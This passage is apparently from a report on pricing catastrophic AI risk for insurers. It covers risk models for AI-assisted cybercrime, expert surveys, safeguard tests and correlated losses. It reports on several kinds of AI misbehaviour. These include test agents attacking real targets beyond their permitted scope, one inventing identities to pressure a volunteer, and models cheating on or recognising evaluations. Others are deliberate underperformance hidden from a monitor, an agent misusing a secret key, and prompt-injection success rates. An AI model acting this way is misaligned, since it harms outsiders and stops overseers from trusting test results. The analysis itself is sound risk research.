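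For each scenario, the researchers first estimated a baseline in which attackers get no useful help from AI. In their model of ransomware against small businesses, 10 gangs make 200 attempts each per year, 6.4 percent of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim about $0.8 million. That comes to 128 successful attacks and $102 million a year. Some of these inputs are rough. The researchers estimated 150 attempts per gang from what ten people could manage, 350 from past counts of successes, and 400 from how often a gang needs a payout to stay motivated. They settled on 200, with a range of 75 to 500. They could check the result against recorded ransom payments. Scaled up to all such attackers, the baseline implies about $600 million a year in payments, and the tracing firm Chainalysis counted $813 million in 2024.

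No such records connect an AI model's test scores to crime. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), the companion paper, explains that the relationship is too complex to calculate directly, so the researchers rely on structured expert judgment, as the nuclear industry does. They tied each factor to one of two benchmarks, or standard tests. Cybench uses puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses real software flaws that outsiders had reported for rewards. They ranked each benchmark's tasks by difficulty and asked, in effect, what value the factor would take if attackers had an AI that could solve every task up to a given difficulty.

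The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine answered these questions for the small-business model. For each of ten factors and five levels of difficulty, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay in between. They then discussed their answers in a workshop and answered again. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently because they had overlooked it. Repeating this for the other eight models would have taken too long, so the researchers had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five imaginary experts, and asked one human expert to pick out implausible answers.

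Murray and colleagues report results at three levels of AI capability: a baseline, a current level representing the best models of October 2025, and a saturated level representing an AI that can reliably solve all of the benchmark tasks. Matching a real model to these levels requires some approximation. The best BountyBench entry they knew of, an OpenAI system, had solved five tasks, which they ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty out of 47. They added up the ranks and treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder.

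AI at the current level raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in the amateur's invoice fraud, and saturated AI raised it further. The expected loss fell for espionage and for ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts thought that present tools would get in the way of skilled attackers, and they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which lowered the average. For ransomware against small businesses, their estimates were as follows:

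| Average yearly loss, $ million | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current AI (October 2025) | 9 | 103 | 1,749 |
| Saturated AI | 30 | 196 | 2,910 |

The most likely value for current AI is almost the same as the $102 million baseline, and saturated AI roughly doubles it. The human experts expected much larger increases, in places more than ten times as large. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were as much as 70 percent lower. Nobody knows yet which group is closer to the truth. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a report from a workshop on these methods, lists calibration against real outcomes as a key unresolved challenge and notes that human expert groups also disagree with one another.

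The spread in the last column of the table describes uncertainty about the average year, not the loss in a bad year. Five percent of the simulated answers put that average above $1.7 billion. To get exceedance losses, a modeller would have to add the variation from one year to the next. If the baseline's 128 attacks were independent, this variation would be small, typically about 11 attacks either way. It would be far larger if a single flaw exposed thousands of businesses at once, which is the case a catastrophe insurer worries about. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling extreme losses separately, because experts find it hard to allow for them when they estimate an average.

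Adding up the nine models doesn't give a total for cybercrime either. The researchers kept each scenario narrow, chose them partly because such attacks have been common, and did not model how defenders would respond. The current level is also a year old. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which according to Trout and colleagues can find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser, so the saturated figures are probably the better starting point for an insurer today.

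### Shares for factors, not for companies

Murray and colleagues also divided the increase in risk among the four factors in their formula. They used Shapley values, which the previous section mentioned as a way of dividing a loss between developers. Because the factors multiply, they worked with logarithms, which turn a product into a sum. Each factor's share then depends only on how much that factor grew.

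Suppose that AI raises the number of gangs by half, raises attempts per gang by 10 percent, doubles the chance of success and leaves the damage per success unchanged. The yearly loss grows 3.3-fold, from $102 million to $338 million. The natural logarithms of 1.5, 1.1, 2 and 1 are 0.41, 0.10, 0.69 and 0. Dividing each by their sum attributes 34 percent of the increase to the number of gangs, 8 percent to attempts, 58 percent to the chance of success and none to damage. In the actual models, no single factor always had the largest share, and attempts per attacker never did. Some shares were negative because the simulated experts expected AI to hinder the attacker on those factors.

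Such shares could help a company decide which defences to pay for, but they can't show which developer is responsible, because the risk models don't distinguish between developers. The risk models include an AI with a benchmark score, and Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have complete access to its capabilities. Two developers whose AIs scored the same would therefore have the same effect on the estimated loss, even if one company's safeguards stopped 90 percent of misuse and the other had none. The researchers left safeguards out because determined attackers could still get around them. They suggest later adding a fifth factor, the chance that an attacker obtains unrestricted access, which would differ between companies.

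### How uncertainty multiplies along a chain

Breaking a scenario into steps lets experts see exactly where they disagree, which is one of the main reasons Murray and colleagues give for publishing their numbers. It also makes the disagreement in the final answer much larger. Suppose that one group plots an attack each year and has to get through six steps, and that three equally credible experts assess its chances:

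| | Chance of passing each step | Chance of passing all six |
|---|---|---|
| First expert | 15% | 0.0011% |
| Second expert | 30% | 0.073% |
| Third expert | 60% | 4.7% |

The first and third experts differ by a factor of 4 on each step and by a factor of about 4,100 on the whole plot.

The insurer then has to combine the experts' answers. If it averages their estimates for each step, it gets 35 percent per step and 0.18 percent for the plot. If it averages their estimates for the whole plot, it gets 1.6 percent, nearly nine times as much. For an attack that would cost $20 billion, the expected loss is $37 million a year by the first method and $316 million by the second. The second method is better when an expert who overestimates attackers at one step tends to do so at every step. Murray and colleagues allow for this by taking all the factors in each simulated run from the same expert.

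If the errors at different steps were independent, some would cancel out. But if the estimate at each step were 30 percent and might be wrong by a factor of two either way, the final figure would still be uncertain by a factor of about five and a half either way, which is a wide range for a price.

### Asking 272 experts directly

Researchers can also skip the steps and ask people how likely a catastrophe is. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, did so in a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and may then change their own. They recruited 272 people from 37 countries who work on the harms of AI, and 214 of them completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The survey covered 24 risks. For each risk that a participant knew about, they divided 100 percentage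 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, that might occur within five years. They did this once for a world where companies and governments carry on as they are and once for a world with "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks. The average answers for catastrophic harm included these:

| Chance of catastrophic harm, late 2025 to late 2030 | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
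|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

Eighteen of the 24 risks had at least a 10 percent chance under business as usual, and all 24 still had at least a 5 percent chance with mitigations. A 21 percent chance over five years is about 4.6 percent a year, or once in 22 years. Insurers would normally consider a $100 billion disaster that frequent uninsurable.

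However, the survey defined catastrophe broadly. Alongside harms such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, it counted harms no insurer would pay for, like the global collapse of democracy. The financial threshold may also have let in many small losses that add up. Saeri and colleagues raised the threshold from $10 billion because some of the risks already cost more than that in a year. A liability insurer pays event by event, so it can't use a probability that mixes one $100 billion attack with a million frauds of $100,000 each.

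The insurer also cannot add up the 24 answers, because the risks clearly overlap and the researchers did not ask for a joint probability. For example, an AI model that helps somebody design a pathogen could belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If the 18 larger risks were independent and each had exactly a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 percent. If the same few disasters accounted for all of them, it could be as low as 21.5 percent, the highest single answer.

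The panel's estimates probably lean high. Some participants volunteered, and people who choose to answer surveys about AI risk may worry about it more than others do. Saeri and colleagues note that subject experts usually assign higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) do. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030, but they used far higher death thresholds, 800 million in one case. Participants also had to imagine for themselves what "pragmatic" measures would be, so the fall from 21 to 12 percent does not measure the effect of any particular policy.

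The survey also asked who should deal with these risks, and participants gave the most responsibility to general-purpose AI developers and governments. The survey gives a high estimate of the total risk, but it doesn't show how much comes from each company because participants rated developers as a single group.

### Biological misuse

The Delphi study grouped biological weapons with malware and autonomous weapons, so its 21 percent is a poor guide to the risk from pathogens alone. *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, covered a narrower risk. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at about 0.3 percent a year, rising to about 1.5 percent if AI models could match a team of expert virologists at solving laboratory problems. The higher rate comes to about 7 percent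 over five years, a third of the Delphi figure. The death threshold was only a tenth of the Delphi study's, but the Delphi category also included attacks that caused financial losses and no deaths.

The two studies may differ for good reasons, but neither group had much evidence to check its answers against. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) explains that cybersecurity panels can draw on decades of breach reports and lists of known flaws, while biosecurity panels have to reason about attacks that have never happened. It recommends panels that include specialists in biological weapons and biodefence, as well as people who can interpret AI test results. Wider expertise should catch some mistakes, such as treating a difficult laboratory step as easy, but without a record of such attacks, the insurer's estimate of biological risk still rests almost entirely on opinion. Biological risk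 made up two-thirds of the expected loss in the invented model above.

### Scenarios nobody has listed

A catastrophe model estimates losses only from the scenarios it includes. Murray and colleagues say that entirely new AI threats would need a different method from theirs. One reason is that if nobody attempts a certain kind of attack today, its baseline is zero, and multiplying zero cannot estimate how common the attack will become when AI makes it possible.

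All nine of their models start with a human attacker who uses AI. In the July break-in at Hugging Face, the AI model acted by itself. Even a careful team's list of cyber scenarios did not include a kind of incident that occurred seven months after the list was published. Trout and colleagues worry about another gap, the harm from large numbers of AI agents (systems that act with little supervision) interacting in ways their makers did not foresee. They doubt that more than fifty people in the world study this full-time.

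They also find some encouragement in the history of nuclear power, where they say insurers were rating accident risk remarkably well by the 1970s despite having very little data. Those insurers employed engineers and inspected the plants. But the ways a reactor can fail change slowly, whereas a new AI model may be able to do things that no earlier model could.

A modeller can add a line to the table for unlisted disasters, but has to guess its size. Suppose the invented model gets a fourth line for such disasters, each costing $20 billion. If the chance of one is 0.1 percent a year, the expected loss rises by $20 million and neither exceedance loss changes. If it is 0.6 percent, the expected loss rises by $120 million and the 1-in-100 loss rises from $3 billion to $20 billion. An insurer could not tell from anything that has happened so far which of the two probabilities to use.

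## Finding evidence that tells one developer's risk from another's

An insurer can be very unsure of the total risk and still have some idea how developers compare. Two experts might disagree tenfold about the chance of an AI-assisted attack on a power grid but agree that one developer's model is twice as likely as another's to be involved. The insurer would base such a comparison on what each model can do, how easily people can misuse or steal it, how it behaves when nobody intends harm, and who has access to it. Developers produce most of this evidence, and none of it directly measures the chance of a large loss.

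| Evidence | What it measures | Who controls it | Why it may not predict a large loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests | What a model could help with | Mostly the developer | Attackers need more than knowledge |
| Red-teaming (simulated attacks on safeguards) | How often safeguards fail | The developer and testers it invites | Real attackers have more time |
| Security against theft | Protection of the model's weights | The developer | Thefts are rare and may go unnoticed |
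| Internal deployment | What AI agents do inside the company | The developer | Outsiders see little of it |
| Usage and customers | How many people could misuse a model | The developer's billing records | One customer can cause the whole loss |
| Incidents and near misses | Failures that somebody noticed | Whoever noticed them | Nobody knows how many small failures precede a disaster |
| Audits and governance | Whether a company follows its rules | An auditor, within the access it gets | The rules may miss the danger |

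### Capability tests and their thresholds

Developers publish much of this evidence in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the flagship model that the company released in September. OpenAI placed Astra at Critical, its highest level, for cybersecurity, at High for biological and chemical weapons, and below High for the ability to improve AI systems. The biological rating draws on four tests of laboratory skill, including these three:

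| Test | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct | OpenAI's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Correcting errors in published lab protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Practical knowledge that people rarely write down | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |

OpenAI counts refusals as correct because a model that declines to answer may know the answer. On the last test, this lifts Astra's score above the threshold. An underwriter needs both scores. An ordinary user would encounter the refusals, so the lower score is closer to the help that person would get. Someone who stole the weights could train the refusals away, so the higher score is a better guide to the danger from theft, though it probably overstates what the model knows.

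These tests show whether a model knows as much as a good specialist, but an attack also takes materials, equipment and someone willing to carry it out. The tests also stop distinguishing between developers once every leading model does well on them. OpenAI is considering retiring two of the four because they may have reached that point.

An underwriter can't put OpenAI's thresholds and Anthropic's on one scale. OpenAI grades a model's capabilities before safeguards. In biology, High means that a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, and Critical means that it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. Under its policy, Anthropic instead assesses the absolute risk that remains after safeguards, and sometimes compares it with the risk from competitors. A very dangerous model with excellent safeguards would rank high by OpenAI's method and low by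 Anthropic's. To convert one rating into the other, the underwriter would have to know how often the safeguards fail, which is what it was trying to find out.

The labels also depend on how cautious a company is. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) announced that the company could no longer rule out the Critical level for Astra, based on internal tests and expert opinion. A less careful company with the same results might have waited for proof, so an insurer that added a surcharge for every Critical rating would be charging OpenAI partly for its candour. Scores are also hard to compare between one company's own reports. OpenAI warns that readers should generally not compare the safety scores in its older cards with those in the new ones, because its tests and graders change.

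### How long the safeguards hold

Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, tested Astra with 1,810 prompt injection attacks from its public competitions. In these attacks, hidden instructions in a web page or document try to take control of an AI agent. When an attacker had 15 attempts at each scenario, the estimated chance of at least one success against Astra was 8.5 percent, about a third of the 27.0 percent for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

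That advantage depends on the number of attempts. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The figures above correspond to about 0.6 percent per attempt for Astra and 2.1 percent for Sol. With 100 attempts the chances would be 45 percent and 88 percent, so Astra's risk would be only about half of Sol's, and with 1,000 attempts both models would almost certainly fail. The true figures are probably lower because attempts are not independent, and some scenarios may resist every attack. But with enough attempts, the difference between two imperfect safeguards still shrinks, unless the developer notices the repeated attempts and closes the account. An underwriter should therefore ask how quickly a developer detects such attempts as well as how often its model refuses.

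Developers also train their models against simulated attackers, so a test that resembles the training will overstate how well the model resists attack. OpenAI addressed this in its jailbreak tests by taking half of the jailbreaks (prompts meant to get past a model's refusals) from an attacking model it had not used in training. An insurer could go further and choose the attackers itself, without telling the developer in advance.

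### Two developers in the same test

In July the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models, ran seven models through the same kind of hacking exercise, for a total of 122 runs. The agents had to break into a simulated network. AISI gave them internet access so that they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes ten runs in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to press a volunteer into approving it. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

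| | Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | Five other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 43 | 35 | 44 |
| Runs with unsanctioned actions | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Share of runs | 21% | 3% | 0% |
| Unsanctioned actions | 17 | 2 | 0 |

The share of runs in which Mythos 5 went out of bounds was seven times Sol's. If the runs were independent and the two models equally prone to this behaviour, there would be only about a 2 percent chance of Sol accounting for one or none of the ten bad runs. An insurer might see that as a good reason to charge Anthropic more.

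However, the runs were not independent. One agent left messages on GitHub, a code-sharing site, offering to collaborate with other agents and giving instructions for reusing the accounts it had created. Later agents found and used them. According to OpenAI (2026), its own model reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public. AISI reports that the 19 actions came mainly from one sustained line of activity by a Mythos 5 agent. If the insurer counts linked runs as a single episode, it has very few episodes for either model and no real evidence that the models differ. In some runs, AISI had also misconfigured the instructions, so the agent wrongly believed it had to go out of bounds to finish the task. An underwriter would want to know how many of those runs each model had.

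A little earlier, AISI had ranked the two companies the other way round in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which measured how often models broke the rules of its hacking tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates of 11.4 to 14.1 percent for three OpenAI models and 7.8 to 9.1 percent for two Anthropic models. AISI ran GPT-5.4 475 times. If it ran the others about as often, the gap between Sol (12.6 percent) and Claude Mythos Preview (7.8 percent) would arise by chance less than one time in 50. An underwriter could therefore find respectable statistical evidence for either ranking. However, the two analyses used different tests and some different models, and most rule-breaking in the earlier one was far less serious than inventing identities to deceive a stranger.

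Small changes to a test can affect the results more than the choice of developer. After the July incident, AISI simulated the same temptation and ran Astra through it. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. That is a thirtyfold drop for one model, compared with the sevenfold gap between two developers' models in July. Astra did better in OpenAI's own test, which planted tempting but forbidden targets in very hard hacking tasks. Sol attacked those targets 55.4 percent of the time and Astra never did.

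An insurer may reasonably infer that both companies' models sometimes attack outsiders when a task is hard and they have open internet access, and that Mythos 5 deserves closer scrutiny on this point. A sevenfold difference in price would go well beyond the evidence. AISI also found no clear link between capability and cheating, and it thinks the details of training matter a lot. This suggests rating each model separately, since a company's next model may behave quite differently from its last.

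### When a model recognises a test

Some models detect that they are being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, read Astra's written reasoning and found that 41.1 percent of samples mentioned that it might be in an evaluation, compared with 27.7 percent for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. At Astra's highest setting, the figure was 50.6 percent. Partly for this reason, Apollo does not regard Astra's low rate of misbehaviour in the tests as substantial evidence about how well-behaved it is.

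Suppose that two models each misbehave in 2 percent of real tasks but never when they recognise a test. If one recognises 41.1 percent of tests and the other 27.7 percent, a tester would see misbehaviour rates of 1.2 and 1.4 percent, and the first model would look nearly a fifth safer. Tests can also overstate risk, since a model may do something reckless because it thinks that nothing around it is real. AISI notes that models in earlier incidents had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before going out of bounds. An underwriter therefore can't correct test scores by adding a standard margin.

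OpenAI tried one check on this problem. It had both Astra and Sol redo the last step of 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to AI agents, using simulated tools. Astra received 53 percent fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol, and 57 percent fewer when OpenAI left out the tasks where either model had mentioned a test. So Astra's advantage did not come from tests it openly recognised, though it may have recognised others without mentioning them.

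A model could also do badly on purpose to seem less dangerous. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. When the company also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading Astra's reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of the deliberate mistakes. The same monitor caught nearly all of Sol's. The result shows only that Astra can do this when instructed, but it still makes a low capability score weaker evidence for Astra than for its predecessor.

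Cheating also makes scores unstable, because they depend on how the evaluator counts it. METR, a non-profit organisation, measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete, and according to AISI, cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol this year. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks properly, cheats on 20 and fails 30. Its success rate is 70 percent if cheating counts as success, 50 percent if it counts as failure, and 62.5 percent if the evaluator discards those tasks. An insurer that used such a score in its formula would have to set the rule for counting cheating beforehand, or the premium would depend on a choice that has little to do with the developer's risk.

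Testers can't rely on asking a model whether it cheated. In AISI's experiments, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was not much more reliable. The Decoder reports that Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the forbidden action in 40 percent of cases, and that Anthropic's Opus 4.7 wrote down no reasoning in 87 percent. AISI's automated monitor, which read both reasoning and actions, may have missed some cases. If it missed more for one developer than for another, that would distort the ranking.

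### Theft, internal use and customers

A record of no known thefts is weak evidence that a developer's model weights are secure. If one developer has a 1 percent chance each year of losing its weights and another a 3 percent chance, their chances of going ten years without a theft are 90 percent and 74 percent, so a decade without one would only slightly favour the first. A skilled thief might also leave no sign. OpenAI reports that it encrypts the saved copies of Astra and restricts who can use them, which is useful to know but does not show whether the protections work. An underwriter could pay specialists to try to break in, as some cyber insurers do, and could ask how many employees are able to copy the weights.

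Internal deployment, the use of models inside the company that built them, should get more attention than it usually does in policies written for products. Developers give their own staff new models early and let agents work on important systems. OpenAI's 54,218 simulated tasks are unusually concrete evidence of the risks. Astra received 34 serious flags, or about one in 1,600 tasks. In one case, when a user asked it to investigate duplicate notifications, Astra extracted a secret key from a running service and used the key to read the company's messages.

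Neither model received a flag at the highest severity, which OpenAI reserves for misbehaviour that forms part of a broader plan. When something doesn't happen in *n* independent trials, its true rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95 percent confidence, which here is one in 18,000 tasks. If a company's agents carried out 100,000 tasks a day, the results would be compatible with anything from no such cases ever to five a day. A test with no severe failures therefore can't distinguish a developer with a tiny chance of disaster from one with a substantial chance, unless the test is vastly larger than this one.

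Usage is the easiest item for an insurer to verify, because developers bill for it. But it measures exposure, and risk depends as much on who the customers are as on how many there are. OpenAI planned to give Astra's most advanced hacking functions to a group of testers first and expand access later for defensive work. Fifty people with those functions could add more cyber risk than a million using the ordinary version. Reputable customers are not always safe either, since their reputation can get them access with fewer safeguards, as when developers trusted AISI to run the models without their filters.

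### Incidents and near misses

Other incidents happened in tests run by contractors. Irregular, a security company that tests OpenAI's models, told the models they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake gave them access. The fictional target's name happened to match that of a real website, and one model broke into the site. Anthropic has found four incidents in which Claude was told the same thing but was connected to the internet by mistake, all in tests built by a single partner. A developer's incident count therefore depends partly on how much testing it does and which contractors it hires.

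The number of near misses a developer reports also depends on how hard it looks for them. Suppose that developer P has 10 serious near misses a year and detects 90 percent of them, while developer Q has 30 and detects 20 percent. P reports nine and Q reports six. An insurer that charged by the number of reports would charge the safer company more and give both a reason to look less carefully. To avoid this, the insurer could reward thorough monitoring separately and plant a known number of harmless violations to measure what share each developer catches.

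Trout and colleagues want insurers to build a shared incident database, as they have for cyber insurance. They also recommend mandatory disclosure of severe incidents, detailed technical reports as a condition of settling major claims, and a voluntary, anonymous database at NIST, the US standards agency, modelled on NASA's reporting system for aviation. Anonymity encourages people to report, and the voluntary database would help modellers estimate how often each kind of failure occurs. But its records wouldn't name developers, so insurers would have to use the mandatory disclosures and claims reports to tell developers apart. Those reports would need to include the number of tasks the system had performed, because ten failures in a thousand tasks is a much higher failure rate than ten in a billion.

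### A single score for each developer

Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers use test scores in place of loss records and treat audits against recognised standards as a sign of lower risk. AI Frontiers proposes combining such evidence in a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent score similar to a credit rating that would set the safety surcharge on each developer's catastrophe bonds. An industry consortium or standards body would compile the index using evidence from organisations such as METR, Apollo and AISI, and from auditors such as the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. Developers would have to publish risk measurements and submit to audits, and the first bonds would be small while the method matured.

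The index would rank developers correctly only if the weights on its parts matched the sizes of the dangers. Suppose that P's safeguards remove 90 percent of the risk from misuse and 50 percent of the risk from theft, while Q's remove 60 percent and 85 percent. An index with equal weights gives P 70 points and Q 72.5, so P pays a slightly higher premium.

| Expected loss without safeguards, $ million a year | Left after P's safeguards | Left after Q's safeguards |
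|---|---|---|
| Misuse 20, theft 5 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| Misuse 5, theft 20 | 10.5 | 5 |

If misuse is the larger danger, P is much safer than the other company and the index ranks the two in the wrong order. If theft is the larger danger, the order is right but the small gap in scores greatly understates the difference in risk. The correct weights come from the scenario estimates in the previous section, which may be wrong by a factor of five or more.

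The index would also have to account for what each model can do, not only its developer's safety practices. If P's model were twice as dangerous as Q's, the first row of the table would show $9 million for P and $8.75 million for Q, even though P's safety practices had not changed.

The evaluators would also need equal access to every developer. Apollo had three days with Astra, and could read its reasoning for two of them. AISI ran out of time for some of its planned tests. Anthropic has agreed to give METR wide access to its transcripts for an investigation of the four incidents. A developer that opens its records will usually reveal more problems than one that allows a short visit, so the index would reward secrecy unless it penalised it. The index also couldn't be checked against past catastrophes in the way that credit-rating agencies can check their grades against thousands of defaults,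 and developers would start training for its tests as soon as money depended on them.

### What only the developer knows

A developer knows more than any outsider about its failed tests, weak safeguards and near misses, but it has good reasons to understate them. A lower estimate of its risk means a lower premium, and a written admission that a model is dangerous could help a victim's lawyers show that the company knew. Insurers can often refuse to pay if a customer has lied about facts, but it is hard to prove that a customer lied about a probability. OpenAI's announcement about Astra shows that companies sometimes publish bad news about their own models, although no premium depended on that announcement.

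*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a way to pay people for honest estimates. For disasters too large for private insurers, the government would promise to cover the losses, and every developer that trained a model above a certain size would pay a fee for each training run. An agency would estimate the damage from each kind of disaster, and a yearly survey of independent experts, insurers, government bodies and developers would supply the probabilities. Through the survey, a developer could show how worried it is without disclosing secrets that might help an attacker.

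Nobody will know for years, if ever, which answers were right, so the agency can't pay for accuracy. Trout would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule that the psychologist Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each respondent answers a question and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. The first part of the payment is

information score = ln (actual share giving your answer ÷ average predicted share for that answer)

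where ln is the natural logarithm and the average is geometric (the *n*th root of *n* predictions multiplied together). An answer earns money if it is more common than people predicted. The second part rewards good predictions. It is zero for a perfect forecast of the shares and negative for any other.

Suppose the survey asks whether a certain kind of model has at least a 1 percent yearly chance of causing a $1 billion loss. Every expert starts out thinking that yes and no are equally likely, then sees some private evidence. If the true answer is yes, 60 percent of experts will see something worrying. If it is no, 20 percent will. An expert who has seen something worrying puts the chance of yes at 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.2), or 75 percent, and so expects 50 percent of the others to answer yes. One who has not puts the chance at a third and expects 33 percent to answer yes.

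If everyone answers honestly, the information scores are as follows:

| | True answer is yes (60% say yes) | True answer is no (20% say yes) |
|---|---|---|
| Score for saying yes | +0.34 | −0.59 |
| Score for saying no | −0.34 | +0.24 |

In the first column, for example, the average prediction for yes is 42.5 percent, so a yes scores ln (0.60 ÷ 0.425), or 0.34 points. A worried expert thinks the first column is three times as likely as the second, so saying yes earns 0.11 points on average, while saying no loses 0.19. For an expert who isn't worried, saying no earns 0.05 and saying yes loses 0.28, so each does best by telling the truth. The method works because people who have seen worrying evidence expect others to have seen it too, so they think the rest of the group is underestimating how many will say yes.

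A developer may also have a financial reason to lie, because its answer may affect its own fee. In the example, a worried developer that lies gives up 0.30 points. If the lie would cut its fee by $600,000, each point has to be worth about $2 million before honesty is more profitable. Trout suggests either raising the payments dramatically or ignoring a developer's answers when the agency calculates that developer's fee. In the second case, developers as a group would still gain if they all understated the risk, but each would have a reason to give a higher estimate, since that raises only its competitors' fees. Each would also have a motive to exaggerate the risk, limited only by the payments for honesty and everyone else's answers.

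### Objections to the survey

The Bayesian Truth Serum makes honesty the best choice only for respondents who expect most others to be honest. Developers could therefore agree to understate the risk together, as Trout acknowledges. He would fine collusion heavily, reward whistleblowers, and bar participants from polling experts shortly before the survey, since they could copy the results into their predictions. He would also require the vast majority of respondents to be independent. If five of 100 respondents were developers, their collusion could move the result by at most five percentage points.

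That protection also dilutes the private knowledge the survey is meant to collect. If only the five developers had seen the worrying evidence and all of them honestly said yes, the result would still be 95 percent no. The scoring rule would count yes as surprisingly common, because five people said it when the group expected one. But the agency would have to give those answers extra weight when it set the fee, and Trout does not specify how.

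Experts can also honestly make the same mistake. AISI employs some of the people best placed to judge what AI agents will do, and before July it considered open internet access an acceptable risk in its tests. It did not expect agents to use that access against real people. Such experts, answering honestly in June, would probably have given a low estimate. Trout responds that larger payments encourage respondents to look for better information. This helps when someone has that information or could easily get it. If all respondents have the same information, they make the same prediction and the payments shrink towards zero. Trout says that studies of the method so far fit the theory but that the method needs more testing.

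The most serious problem for pricing is how the questions are worded. Trout's example question is how likely a disaster is "for an AI trained on compute x", where x is an amount of computing power. Two developers that used the same amount would get the same estimate, even if one protected its weights far better, and a developer could lower its fee only by training a smaller model. Trout criticises the American nuclear scheme for the same fault, because its fees depended on a plant's maximum power output and so gave operators no reason to take other precautions.

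The agency could ask about each company by name instead. But few outsiders know enough about any one company's safeguards, and the truth serum needs many respondents who each hold some evidence. As a compromise, the question could describe a model and its safeguards, for instance a model of a certain size whose weights are protected to a certain standard. Experts could answer that without inside knowledge, but an auditor would then have to determine which description fits each developer.

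## Modelling how developers' risks move together

How much capital an insurer needs to hold depends on how often several developers suffer a large loss in the same year, as well as on each developer's yearly chance of one. Losses can coincide for three reasons. They may share a cause, such as a testing contractor or a weakness in the technology. One developer's stolen or copied model may make the others' models more dangerous. The companies and their AI agents also react to one another.

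### Two worlds with the same average

Nuclear engineers faced a simple version of this problem with backup equipment. If each of two emergency generators has a 1 percent chance of not starting, and their failures are independent, both fail one time in 10,000. But a single flood or a bad batch of fuel can disable both. The beta-factor model, which dates from the 1970s, splits each unit's chance of failure into an independent part and a part due to causes that disable every unit at once. Beta is the shared part as a fraction of the total. With a beta of 10 percent, both generators fail about 11 times in 10,000, almost always because of a shared cause.

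Suppose three AI developers each have a 1.99 percent chance a year of a loss that uses up a $1 billion policy. In one case, each firm's risk comes entirely from its own mistakes. In the other, each firm has a 1 percent chance of such a loss through its own mistakes, and there is a 1 percent chance of an event that hits all three. A firm avoids the loss only if neither happens, so its chance of a loss is 1 − 0.99 × 0.99, which is again 1.99 percent. In this second case, beta, the share of each firm's risk that comes from the shared event, is about one half.

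| | All causes separate | Half the risk shared |
|---|---|---|
| A given firm fails | 1.99% | 1.99% |
| At least one firm fails | 5.85% | 3.94% |
| At least two firms fail | 0.12% | 1.03% |
| All three fail | 0.0008% | 1.0% |
| Expected loss on the three policies | $59.7 million | $59.7 million |
| 1-in-100 loss | $1 billion | $3 billion |

An insurer that covers only one of the firms faces the same risk in both worlds. An insurer that covers all three has the same expected loss in both, but needs three times as much capital in the second to survive a 1-in-100 year. But sharing also reduces the chance of any failure in a given year. If a single failure is enough to cause a national disaster, the second world has a third fewer disastrous years.

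Even a small shared risk accounts for most of the chance that all three firms fail in the same year. If the shared event has a 0.2 percent chance, and each firm's own risk makes up the rest of its 1.99 percent, the chance that all three fail together is 0.2 percent, about 250 times what it would be if their failures had separate causes. An insurer worried about losing all three policies at once should therefore put most of its effort into estimating the chance of the shared event.

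The beta-factor model is crude because it assumes a shared cause always affects every firm. Real causes often affect only some firms, so later versions of the model add a separate probability for each size of group. Five developers form 26 possible groups of two or more, and nobody has the data to estimate a probability for each.

### Why one firm's record is no help

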